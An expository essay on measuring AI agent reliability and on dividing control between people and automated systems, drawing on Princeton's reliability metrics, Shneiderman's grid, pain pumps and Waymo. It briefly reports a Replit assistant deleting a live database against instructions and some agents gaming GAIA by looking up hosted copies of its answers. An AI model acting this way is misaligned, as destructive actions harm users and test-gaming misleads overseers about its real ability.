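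| | Discrimination | Share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, over tasks that have one (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) |

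Outcome consistency matters to users partly because it affects whether a system treats them alike. Suppose an airline's agent receives the same valid refund request five times and grants it three times. Then p is 0.6 and the score is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. Granting it four times would score 0.36, and five times would score 1. Refusing it every time would also score 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent by this formula. Consistency therefore means little unless accuracy is reported with it. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, the least accurate agent succeeds only 17% of the time but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, close to the 0.83 of the agent with the best overall reliability.

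This formula replaced a faulty one in the preprint, which gave a score of zero to any task whose runs did not all agree, so four successes out of five counted the same as three. The preprint's scores of 30% to 75%, reported in Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's *New Paper*, are therefore not comparable with the current scores of 0.55 to 0.87.

To test robustness, the researchers changed the conditions but kept the tasks the same. They had a language model rewrite each instruction the way people type, with abbreviations and small mistakes, and they changed date formats. They also made tools time out or return errors. Contrary to what one might expect, most agents performed well when tools failed, but some did much worse when the wording changed.

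The result for broken tools may overstate how well the agents handle them. In the paper's pseudocode, the test software breaks 20% of calls but retries each failed call up to three times, with successive 30%, 50% and 70% chances of success, before returning an error to the agent. If the experiment ran this way, only about 2% of calls returned an error (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021), so an agent could score close to 1 without having to recover from many faults.

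A safety score has to account for severity, which an ordinary accuracy score ignores. For example, an AI assistant at the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues combine two safety metrics into one score. They multiply the chance of a violation by its average severity and subtract the result from 1. They keep this score out of the overall average so that good results elsewhere cannot hide a rare disaster.

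The combined safety score can hide a rare disaster. An agent that does something disastrous in one task in a hundred and otherwise keeps to its rules scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. An agent that commits a trivial violation in four tasks in a hundred also scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. A hospital would not regard these agents as equally safe, so it should look at the number of violations at each level of severity.

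### Calibration and discrimination

If an agent's stated confidence showed when it was likely to be wrong, people could check its doubtful work and leave the rest. This depends on both calibration and discrimination. Confidence is calibrated if it matches the success rate, so that the agent is right on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates if it is higher for the agent's successes than for its failures.

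The hospital's AI marks 880 of 1,000 letters correctly. If it reports 88% confidence in every mark, it is perfectly calibrated, but the score doesn't help the nurse choose which letters to check. If she has time to check 120, she can only choose at random and will find about 14 of the 120 errors.

A second version might make the same errors but report 60% confidence when it is right and 50% when it is wrong. It is badly calibrated, since it succeeds every time it reports 60% and never when it reports 50%. But it discriminates perfectly, so the nurse can find every error by checking the 120 letters marked 50%. The hospital could also correct the calibration by relabelling 60% as 100% and 50% as 0%. Relabelling would not help with the first version, because its confidence contains no information about individual letters.

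The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and in this case the less useful system gets the higher score. The version that always reports 88% confidence scores 0.89, while the version that identifies every error scores 0.83. Rabanser and colleagues use only the Brier score to represent predictability in their overall index, so anyone planning to have people check the doubtful cases should look at discrimination separately.

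The researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination has improved less evenly, and on one of the two sets of tasks it worsened in some of the newest models. Discrimination scores on Princeton University's tracker range from 0.54 to 0.75, where guessing would score 0.5. The most accurate agent, which succeeds on 80% of tasks, has the lowest score, so its confidence ratings give users almost no help in identifying the tasks it failed.

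If an agent reports its confidence only after finishing a task, the report can still help a nurse decide whether to accept a mark, but it comes too late to prevent a mistaken email or payment. For tasks that can't be undone, a tester should ask for the agent's confidence before it acts and score that instead.

### Succeeding every time

Someone who needs an agent to do the same job every day will care more about whether it succeeds every time than about its average performance. Researchers write the chance that all k runs of a task succeed as pass^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds as pass@k.

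Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of runs of every task. If the runs are independent, it will pass eight in a row on a given task 43% of the time (0.9⁸ = 0.43). A second agent always succeeds on half its tasks and succeeds on 80% of runs of the rest. Its average is also 90%, but it passes eight in a row on 58% of tasks (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8⁸ = 0.58). A third agent, which always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and never on the tenth, has the same average but passes eight in a row on 90% of tasks. For a given average, pass^k (the chance of passing k runs in a row, averaged over tasks) is lowest when failures are spread evenly over the tasks.

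The comparison only holds when users repeat the same task. If somebody gives each of these agents eight different tasks picked at random, all three have a 90% chance of completing each task and a 43% chance of completing all eight. A benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that reports pass^k is therefore more useful to a company with a few routine jobs than to a person who asks for something new every day.

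Small samples make pass^k difficult to estimate. The standard method is to run a task n times, count the c successes, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent that succeeds in 8 runs out of 10. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs from ten, and only one of them avoids both failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* treats this as the chance that eight users in a row will be satisfied. But if the true success rate were 80%, that chance would be 0.8⁸, or 17%. The method gives the right answer on average over many experiments, but here one more success would have raised the estimate to 20%, and two more to 100%. The estimate is more dependable when n is much larger than k, or when the tester averages over many tasks.

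Tests of recent models show how misleading average success rates can be. Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 office tasks. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and Kimi-K3 in 57.4%, but Opus succeeded in all 20 runs on 47.5% of tasks and Kimi on only 17.6%. If Opus had had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have passed all 20 runs on fewer than one task in a thousand. Most of its successes must therefore have come from tasks it could do almost every time. A company that used Opus for those tasks and gave the others to its staff would see a much lower failure rate than the average suggests.

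Results on programming tasks are similar. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), models' scores fell by a factor of two to three when they had to succeed in all three runs instead of at least one. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested newer models five times on each task, using code they had not seen before. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 9. But Opus earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, against Astra's 36. Someone who can run an agent several times and check the results might choose Opus, while someone who will use the first answer should prefer Astra.

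A stable overall score can also hide large variation in the results for individual tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest overall score in the same test, changing by only 0.4 points from run to run, but its results on each task varied more than any other model's. The changes cancelled out over the whole set, so the steady overall score gives little assurance to a user with only one task.

### How many trials a claim needs

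A system that has never failed in testing may still fail. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would get through 300 independent trials without a failure about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore conclude with about 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is three divided by the number of trials without a failure. If the system fails once, the tester needs about 475 trials in total to support the same claim.

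The hospital most wants to avoid marking urgent letters as routine, and only urgent letters test for this error. If one letter in five is urgent, its archive of 1,000 letters contains about 200 useful trials. Even if the system caught all of them, the hospital could conclude only that it probably misses fewer than 1.5% of urgent letters. To conclude that it probably misses fewer than 1%, the hospital would need around 1,500 letters, again with no urgent ones missed.

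The trials also have to be independent, and repeated runs of one task don't independently test how the system handles other tasks. Reading 30 letters ten times each produces 300 results, but if the system misreads one doctor's handwriting and none of the 30 letters came from that doctor, the extra readings won't reveal the problem. Repeated runs show how much the system varies on a task, but testing more tasks is necessary to judge how well the results will carry over to new work. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats attempts, tasks and scenarios as separate levels and carries the uncertainty at each level through to the final figure. Without this, evaluators may mistake a chance difference of a few points between two models for a real one.

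This kind of testing cannot establish very low failure rates. To show that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 tasks, a tester would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. Aviation regulators aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, which is not feasible. Safety standards therefore also set requirements for how engineers design and develop a system, and these requirements become stricter as the possible harm increases.

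Testers can find rare failures sooner by looking for them. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to speed up a test: running the system more often, giving it damaged or misleading input, and making its surroundings more difficult. The hospital might test the system on its worst scans and most ambiguous letters. This helps find faults, but the test's failure rate is not the rate to expect in use, where bad scans are less common. To estimate the failure rate in use from the test results, the hospital has to know how often each kind of letter arrives.

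### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues used their metrics to test whether agents become more reliable as they become more capable. The final version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA contains 165 questions that call for web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Only 26 of its 50 airline tasks were usable, because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

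Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also tested the agents with five rewordings of each task, with faults in their tools and with altered data formats. Where a model allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in its output, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than these. Another language model checked the records for broken rules and judged how serious each violation was, which could introduce errors.

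Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, an article by the software company causaLens, gives the preprint's rates for GAIA as about 0.21 a year for accuracy and 0.03 a year for reliability, a sevenfold difference. Fortune (2026) reported that reliability had improved at half the rate of accuracy on one benchmark and a seventh on the other. It gave the one-seventh figure for customer service, but seems to have swapped the two, since the researchers found the weaker progress on GAIA.

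These rates predate the correction to the consistency formula and the addition of the newest models. The main finding held after both changes. According to Princeton University, every new model was noticeably more accurate than its predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. The researchers also blocked several ways for agents to find GAIA's answers, after some agents had gone straight to websites that hosted copies of them.

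The sevenfold difference probably exaggerates how far reliability has fallen behind, because the two scales differ. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. One third of the reliability score comes from robustness, on which even the least accurate agent scores 0.92, so there is little room for that third to improve and raise the overall score. The results for individual metrics are better evidence. Outcome consistency is still modest, and agents still struggle to identify their own mistakes. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a problem.

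The study also included only 26 airline tasks, and an agent that passed all of them could still fail on up to about 11% of similar ones. For each benchmark, the researchers used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and they acknowledge that another might give different results.

The tracker's most recent models are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and newer models have appeared since. The tests of Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra described above measured repeated success on other tasks and did not use most of the twelve metrics, so their results cannot be added to the trend. They do show that, in the second half of 2026, success on one run was still a poor predictor of success on every run.

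### Which metrics matter to the people who use the system

Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring reliability separately from accuracy because current agents are far from perfect, and two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be consistent, which would make the separate measurement unnecessary. In their article for general readers, they estimate that autonomous work with high stakes would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped being a separate concern, and they do not expect agents based on language models to reach this. They acknowledge that a linear extrapolation of their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they think each tenfold reduction in failures will be as hard as the last.

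Their metrics are less independent of accuracy than they intended. An agent that reports complete confidence in every answer has a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so its "predictability" rises when it gets more answers right, even though its confidence remains uninformative. The lowest possible score for outcome consistency also depends on accuracy. It is 0.64 at 90% accuracy and zero at 50%. Above 50% accuracy, both effects should raise reliability scores as accuracy improves, so they do not explain why reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy among the better models.

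The researchers acknowledge that their choice of metrics is partly a matter of judgement, and they fixed the list before running the experiments so that the results could not influence it. Weighting the metrics to produce a single score is a separate problem, because the score can hide differences that matter to users. Two agents on the tracker have the same overall reliability of 0.80, but one scores 0.55 for outcome consistency and 0.99 for robustness, while the other scores 0.69 and 0.92. An airline that wants to treat customers alike might choose the second, and a company whose customers phrase their requests in many ways might choose the first. The overall score would not help either of them decide. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the metrics separate and setting a minimum for each before testing begins, so that a strong result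 on one cannot make up for an unacceptable result on another.

Which reliability metrics matter depends on the user's purpose, so Rabanser and colleagues let users leave out or reweight metrics. A writer looking for ideas would be annoyed by an assistant that suggested the same ones each time. An accountant may want an agent to follow the same steps every month so that an auditor can check them, while a researcher may be happy for it to try whatever works.

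Pan and colleagues add recoverability and governability, which the twelve metrics omit. Recoverability is how quickly people can detect a failure, stop it and reverse its effects. Governability includes whether people can audit the system's decisions and limit what it does. The audit trails that Shneiderman asks engineers to keep would supply much of the evidence for both. For many users, recoverability may matter more than a small difference in accuracy. For example, a booking agent that makes a mistake once a week but lets its owner undo it with one click could be less trouble than one that makes an irreversible mistake once a month.

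The metrics also don't measure whether people can anticipate an agent's failures. The Princeton researchers use "predictability" to refer to the agent's confidence in its own work. But the lift that fails only when it is full has no confidence to measure, and the office staff can still predict its failures. A tester could measure how well users predict an agent's failures by asking them which of a set of new tasks it will get wrong, then comparing their answers with the results.

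Averages over tasks also don't show which people the failures affect. If most of the hospital's errors involve letters from one practice whose doctor writes by hand, the system is unreliable for that doctor's patients even though it works well for everyone else. The hospital should report failures by group of patients as well as by kind of letter.

How reliable an AI system needs to be depends partly on how its output is used. Researchers at Princeton University distinguish agents that assist a person, who reviews the work before it takes effect, from agents whose output takes effect immediately. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time might be acceptable in the first role and unacceptable in the second. Human review justifies accepting a lower success rate only if the reviewer catches enough of the errors, which the hospital has to test with the nurse at work. If the hospital later let the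 AI book appointments from its own marks, it would need to set stricter limits and retest the system against them, even if the software had not changed.

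## Dividing control between the person and the system

A hospital that lets its AI book appointments as well as mark letters has handed over a decision that a nurse used to make. Engineers have tried to describe such transfers since the 1970s, at first on a single scale from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. The scale is still widely used, although its critics believe it has misled designers into thinking that more automation must mean less human control.

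### Ten levels and four stages

The scale comes from research on underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed ways for people to operate remote-controlled craft that search the seabed and recover objects. Divers were reaching depths at which the work became too dangerous, and nobody could yet build a robot to do it alone. One compromise was for the operator to give the computer a short stretch of work, watch it, and take over if something went wrong. Sheridan and Verplank's scale has ten levels:

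| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
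| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person |

The levels differ in several ways at once, although they are numbered as if the person lost a little more control at each one. From level 2 to level 4, the person sees fewer options but still makes the choice. If the person does not respond, a level 5 system waits, whereas a level 6 system acts. From level 7 to level 9, the computer acts in every case, and only the information the person receives differs. No level specifies whether the person can stop an action that has begun or undo it afterwards, although these kinds of control matter most to many users.

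Some of the levels may also be rare in practice. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), which covers software that people and AI use together to explore data, found only five of the ten levels. The most automated systems it reviewed acted on their own and then informed the user.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined the scale by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A car with a collision warning measures the gap to the vehicle in front and calculates whether it is closing too fast, but the driver chooses whether to brake and presses the pedal. Automatic braking automates the last two stages as well. A single level for the whole car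 would not show which stages are automated. The right level therefore depends on the function, a point *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, makes in its summary of the model.

On any one-dimensional scale, more automation means less human control by definition, because each step up gives the computer something the person had. SAE International, an engineering society, defines such a scale for cars. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), explains the higher levels. At Level 2, the driver must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. At Level 3, the driver must be ready to take over when asked, and at Level 4 the car needs no supervision under certain conditions. A Level 5 car would need no supervision anywhere, and no such car exists.

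Shneiderman, who admits printing the one-dimensional scale in his own textbooks, thinks it implies that full automation is the goal. This is a little unfair to Parasuraman and colleagues, who offered their model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. But Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected, and a 2012 report by the US Defense Science Board found the levels unproductive as a roadmap for development. The models also may not predict what operators do. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning accept that models based on how people process information may not describe operators' behaviour in complex systems.

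### The two-dimensional grid

Shneiderman's alternative is a grid with automation on one axis and human control on the other, so a design can be high or low on each.

A phone camera combines a high level of automation with a high level of human control. It sets the focus and exposure and steadies the picture, while the photographer previews the image, chooses the moment and can override the settings. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, a photographer who knows how can correct the focus by tapping the person's face on the screen. Shneiderman recommends this combination for complex, poorly understood tasks whose circumstances vary.

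High automation with little human control suits tasks that need rapid action, such as inflating an airbag or correcting a heartbeat with a pacemaker. Nobody has time to intervene, so engineers have to design these devices carefully and test them extensively beforehand, then monitor them in use. High human control with little automation suits activities that people want to master and do for their own sake, such as playing the piano, baking or riding a bicycle. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines involve little automation and little human control.

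Two more zones at the edges of the grid represent excessive automation and excessive human control. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots had no training in overriding its automatic control system. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a machine could have blocked. Designers prevent these mistakes with interlocks, which make an action impossible under certain conditions. For example, a pilot cannot engage reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear detects that the aircraft is on the ground, and a self-cleaning oven stays locked above 600°F (about 315°C).

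*To automate or not to automate advocating the cliff edge principle* takes almost the opposite view from Shneiderman, arguing that either a person or the automation should control a task because anything in between causes problems. It recommends that engineers hold back a technology's full capabilities until it can take over the task completely. Evidence from Level 2 cars supports this. IIHS reports that drivers' attention tires because supervising the cars is monotonous, and that many drivers trust them too much. But photographers share control with their cameras without harm. The difference seems to be that a photographer is busy with the picture anyway, while a Level 2 driver has to watch for a failure that may not come for weeks. This suggests that designers should avoid only the kinds of shared control that leave a person nothing to do except wait for a fault.

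### Four ways to control pain

Shneiderman illustrates the grid with four designs for the pumps that give hospital patients morphine and similar drugs after surgery or in severe illness.

A simple drip delivers a fixed amount regularly, with little automation and little patient control. A more automated pump varies the dose with the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors, but still gives the patient little control. A third pump has little automation but lets the patient squeeze a trigger for a dose. The fourth, Shneiderman's preferred design, keeps the trigger and adds sensors and machine learning that choose suitable doses for the patient and the disease. It also explains to patients why there are limits, and staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of pumps.

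The grid gives each pump one score for human control, but a patient may control some decisions and not others:

| Decision | Fixed drip | Automatic pump | Pump with a trigger | Trigger and machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (how much pain to put up with) | Staff | Staff, through the pump's settings | Patient, within limits | Patient, within limits |
| Timing of a dose | Staff | Pump | Patient, after the lockout | Patient, if the pump permits it |
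| Amount | Staff | Pump | Patient, by squeezing more or less often | Pump sets each dose, patient affects the total |
| Limits | Staff | Staff and manufacturer | Staff | Staff, manufacturer and pump |
| Stopping | Patient has to ask | Patient has to ask | Patient stops squeezing | Patient stops squeezing |

Some of these entries are inferences, because Shneiderman does not specify every decision. For example, the last entry assumes that his preferred pump gives no dose unless the patient asks for one.

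The pump with a trigger needs two limits to be safe. After each dose, the trigger has no effect for a lockout period, typically 6 to 10 minutes, which prevents several doses in quick succession. The pump also caps the total dose over a period of one to four hours, because doses spaced by the lockout can still add up to a dangerous total. With a 6-minute lockout, a patient who squeezes as often as possible gets about 10 doses an hour, or 40 in four hours. With a 10-minute lockout, the figures are 6 and 24. If staff set a 6-minute lockout and a cap of 20 doses in any four hours, the patient could use up the allowance in just under two hours and would then wait about two more for the next dose, even if they were in severe pain.

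These limits take some control away from the patient, but without them no hospital could safely let the patient use the trigger. Limiting a person's control over one decision can therefore make it safe to give them control over another.

The comparison also raises a difficulty for the grid, because the vertical axis doesn't specify whose control it measures. Shneiderman places both pumps with triggers high on human control, but the patient has less say over the size of each dose with the more automated one, as the old scale would predict. The patient gains explanations and probably safer dosing, while the hospital gains control because it can see every pump.

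### What "high control" could mean

Shneiderman acknowledges that the field still needs objective measures of control and autonomy for different tasks. Without them, people can place the same product at opposite ends of the vertical axis (human control), because "control" may mean that the user sets the goal, approves each step, or can stop the system at any time.

An AI agent can give its user high control in one sense and almost none in others. One agent that books business travel might let the user set the destination and budget but offer no way to interrupt it. Another might ask permission before every click but choose which trips to propose. A third might work through a list that somebody else wrote but let the user stop it. Xu treats over-automation and over-control as different risks, and both could occur in the same agent. For example, a traveller might face 40 requests for permission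 and still have no way to cancel the hotel.

Testers can measure control with practical tasks, as in the lift, but they should test each decision separately. For each one, they should check whether users can set it, change it, stop it while it is happening and undo it afterwards. This gives a profile rather than a point on a grid, so designers could compare two versions of a product without arguing about what "high" means. Testers should check separately whether people can still do these tasks when they are tired or busy.

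### Driverless cars as a test of the grid

In 2020 Shneiderman judged that self-driving cars had high automation but inadequate human control. He hoped that cars with high levels of both would be reliable, safe and trustworthy by 2040, with regional centres supervising thousands of them the way air traffic controllers supervise planes. He also listed situations that would need human-centred controls, including construction zones and directions from the police.

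Since then the American company Waymo has put driverless cars on the streets of several US cities. Waymo reports that in 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. That is a reduction of 82%. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reported reduction was 95%.

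A company's assessment of its own product needs checking, and IIHS has examined a smaller set of data. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. They also had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. That reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage because companies don't have to disclose it. Even so, there is strong evidence that these cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do.

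On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on 5 November, and that another had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction and corrective measures. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles concluded the cars were still making "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite these steps. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but it also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

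The ban is compatible with the 82% figure because Waymo's benchmark for human drivers leaves out freeways, so the comparison is weak evidence of how its cars perform there. Like the lift that failed only when it was full, a system can perform well on average and still have a serious weakness. The incidents don't prove that the cars are worse than people on freeways, since people also drive into roadworks and neither article gives a rate for such incidents.

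Passengers, remote staff and the regulator have different kinds of control over Waymo's cars. Passengers can change the destination, cancel the trip or tell the car to pull over, but they cannot steer, according to Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs*. Remote staff help when a car's software is uncertain how to proceed. Across the industry, such staff give guidance, approvals or clarifications, generally without controlling the steering or brakes, according to a report by Senator Markey's office (2026). Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports that about 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about one for every 43 cars. Only a US-based team that responds to crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).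 The regulator could take the whole fleet off the freeway.

The results for Shneiderman's claim are mixed. If "human control" means a person who can take the wheel, the cars still lack it, and on city streets they are safer than cars that have it. Shneiderman could reply that city driving has become predictable enough to belong with airbags and pacemakers, since his grid allows tasks to need less human control as their conditions become standard. But this reply makes the grid hard to refute, because any safe system with little human control can be moved to the part of the grid where little control is acceptable. Using the grid to make a prediction requires classifying the task before the results are known. Shneiderman did this for roadworks and police directions, and his warning about them has held up well.

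### Tool or teammate

The disagreement about control extends to what people should call these systems. Shneiderman rejects "teammate" because people and computers differ. He argues that designers who stop thinking of computers as partners are more likely to use what computers have and people lack, such as precise sensors and very fast calculation. He also wants to make clear that people are responsible for what happens. He thinks that Tesla's name "Autopilot", for a system that needs active supervision, may have encouraged drivers to be less vigilant.

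Xu prefers to treat a person and an AI system as a joint cognitive system, an idea that the engineers Erik Hollnagel and David Woods developed from the 1980s onwards. They studied the person and the machine as a single unit and judged it by how well the pair kept control of the situation. In Xu's version, the AI can be a collaborator, but the person leads. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) likewise draws on research about human teams, but it also presents Shneiderman's grid as an improvement on the ten levels. One can therefore accept his grid without sharing his objection to AI teammates.

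The case for the team model is strongest when control changes hands. Two parties can share control by working on the same task at once, as a driver and power steering do, or they can trade it, so that one takes over from the other. Unlike a hammer, an agent may have to hand over a half-finished job. If it has spent three days organising a conference, whoever takes over needs to know what it has booked, whose replies it is waiting for and what it was about to do. People who study teams know a good deal about handovers, and their findings are worth using even if one objects to the word "team".

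Shneiderman has the better argument about responsibility. A manager who blames "our AI colleague" for a cancelled booking is hiding that somebody gave the software permission to cancel it. Xu's insistence on human leadership leads to the same conclusion, so the remaining dispute is largely about whether the word "teammate" makes people less careful. An experiment could settle much of it by giving two groups the same software, calling it a tool to one group and a teammate to the other, and comparing how often each group checks the software's work.

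### Tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

A person who presses a button every few seconds might have less real control than one who never touches the machine. Neither the levels nor the grid explains why, but the idea of meaningful human control, which came out of the debate over autonomous weapons, addresses this. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

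A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The automatic pain pump does this badly because its sensors do not assess how much pain the patient feels, which is the main reason for giving the drug. The pump with a trigger does better, though it is a much simpler machine. A car that drives into a construction closure also fails to track the crew's reason for closing the road, which was to keep vehicles out.

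Tracing requires someone involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to accept that others may hold them responsible for its effects. This person can be someone other than the operator, such as the doctor who set the pump's limits, provided the doctor knows how the pump applies them. A technician who signs a form without understanding the system would not meet this condition.

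A system can meet one condition without meeting the other. After the incidents in May, people at Waymo knew that its cars might enter construction zones and were answerable for how they responded, so tracing was possible in November even though tracking failed. A system might also respond well to every relevant reason without anyone in the organisation understanding it well enough to answer for it.

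Both conditions are abstract, but testers can check them. For tracking, they can list the reasons that should affect the system's behaviour, vary them one at a time and observe whether the behaviour changes, for instance by putting cones across a lane on a test track. For tracing, they can ask who is meant to satisfy the condition, then have that person predict what the system will do in a dozen unfamiliar cases. The hardest part is deciding whose reasons count. A passenger late for a flight and a road worker standing behind the cones want different things from the car, and the philosophical account does not rank their reasons. Meeting both conditions also doesn't guarantee that anyone can intervene, so a stop control needs a separate test.

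### Giving an agent a goal instead of steps

Most advice on designing interfaces assumes that a person takes one step at a time and watches the result. Shneiderman's own principles include a continuous display of the things the user is working on, rapid and reversible actions, feedback on each action, and progress indicators. For AI in particular, he points to a set of 18 guidelines that Saleema Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2019. They fall into four groups:

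| When | Guidelines |
|---|---|
| At first use | Make clear what the system can do, and how well it can do it |
| In normal use | Act or interrupt at a suitable time; show information relevant to the task; follow social norms; avoid reinforcing unfair biases |
| When it is wrong | Make the system easy to call up, easy to dismiss and easy to correct; do less, or ask, when the user's goal is unclear; explain why the system did what it did |
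| Over time | Remember recent interactions; learn from the user's behaviour; adapt cautiously; invite specific feedback; show how the user's actions will affect the system; provide overall settings; announce changes |

Most of these guidelines still apply to agents, but agents change what some of them require. A traveller who tells an agent to "get me to Leeds by ten on Thursday" lets it make choices that the traveller would make on separate screens of a booking site. The guidelines recommend showing how the traveller's actions will affect the agent in future. That may help, but showing how the agent's next action will affect the traveller is more urgent. An easy way to dismiss an unwanted suggestion is enough, but dismissing an agent does not recover money it has already spent.

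*Assistant or Actor?* notes that general-purpose agents can take a wider range of actions than cockpit automation, and that people find those actions harder to anticipate. The same agent may handle tasks that differ greatly in privacy, stakes and reversibility, so one setting for the whole agent is unlikely to suit them all. The study also cites research by Adam and colleagues in which people felt more in control when they handed over a task themselves than when the system took the initiative. This finding concerns only people's sense of control, but it is a reason for an agent to ask before starting a task nobody requested.

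*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) classifies agents by the role left to the user. An operator directs every action, a collaborator plans and works alongside the agent, a consultant gives advice while the agent leads, an approver is asked only about certain risky steps, and an observer can only watch the agent and switch it off. The paper also sets out the controls users need. A collaborator must be able to take over at any point, hand the work back, and see the same record of progress as the agent. An observer needs an emergency off switch and a log of the agent's activity. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which companies can use to rate the risk of agents they build, uses the same roles and requires stricter governance as autonomy rises.

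The scheme leaves two questions open for any designer of an agent. The first is how the agent can identify a consequential step that nobody listed in advance, if users approve only the consequential ones. The second is what happens after somebody presses the off switch. An agent that stops halfway may have bought the ticket to Leeds but not yet moved the meeting that clashes with it, so the off switch should bring up a list of what the agent has done, what is still pending and what the user can reverse.

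Limits like those on the pain pump could also cover the unlisted steps. The pump's limits hold whatever the patient's reason for squeezing the trigger, so its designers did not have to foresee every reason. A traveller can likewise give an agent a card with £150 on it, access to one calendar and no permission to send email. These limits work even when the agent misjudges which steps matter, provided that the bank and the email service enforce them rather than relying on the agent to follow an instruction.

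### Assigning each decision

Designers can assign control one decision at a time. They can start by listing everything the system might decide, including the steps between the user's request and the result. For each decision, they can then consider how much time is available, whether anyone can undo the action, what is at stake and how predictable the system is in those conditions.

Designers should first check whether a person can act in time, by comparing the time available before the action has to happen with the time a person needs to notice the situation, understand it and respond. A car at 65 miles an hour covers about 29 metres a second, so it travels about 290 metres if a remote assistant needs ten seconds to respond. When people are too slow, the system has to act alone, and they exercise control by setting limits beforehand and reviewing the records afterwards.

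When there is time, the choice depends mostly on reversibility and stakes. If the user can easily undo an action and would notice a mistake in time, the system can act and then report what it did (level 7 on the old scale). Otherwise, the system should ask first (level 5). A timed veto (level 6) is risky for anything serious, because the system takes silence as agreement even when the user is asleep. High stakes also justify a hard limit that neither the user nor the system can exceed, like the cap on the pump.

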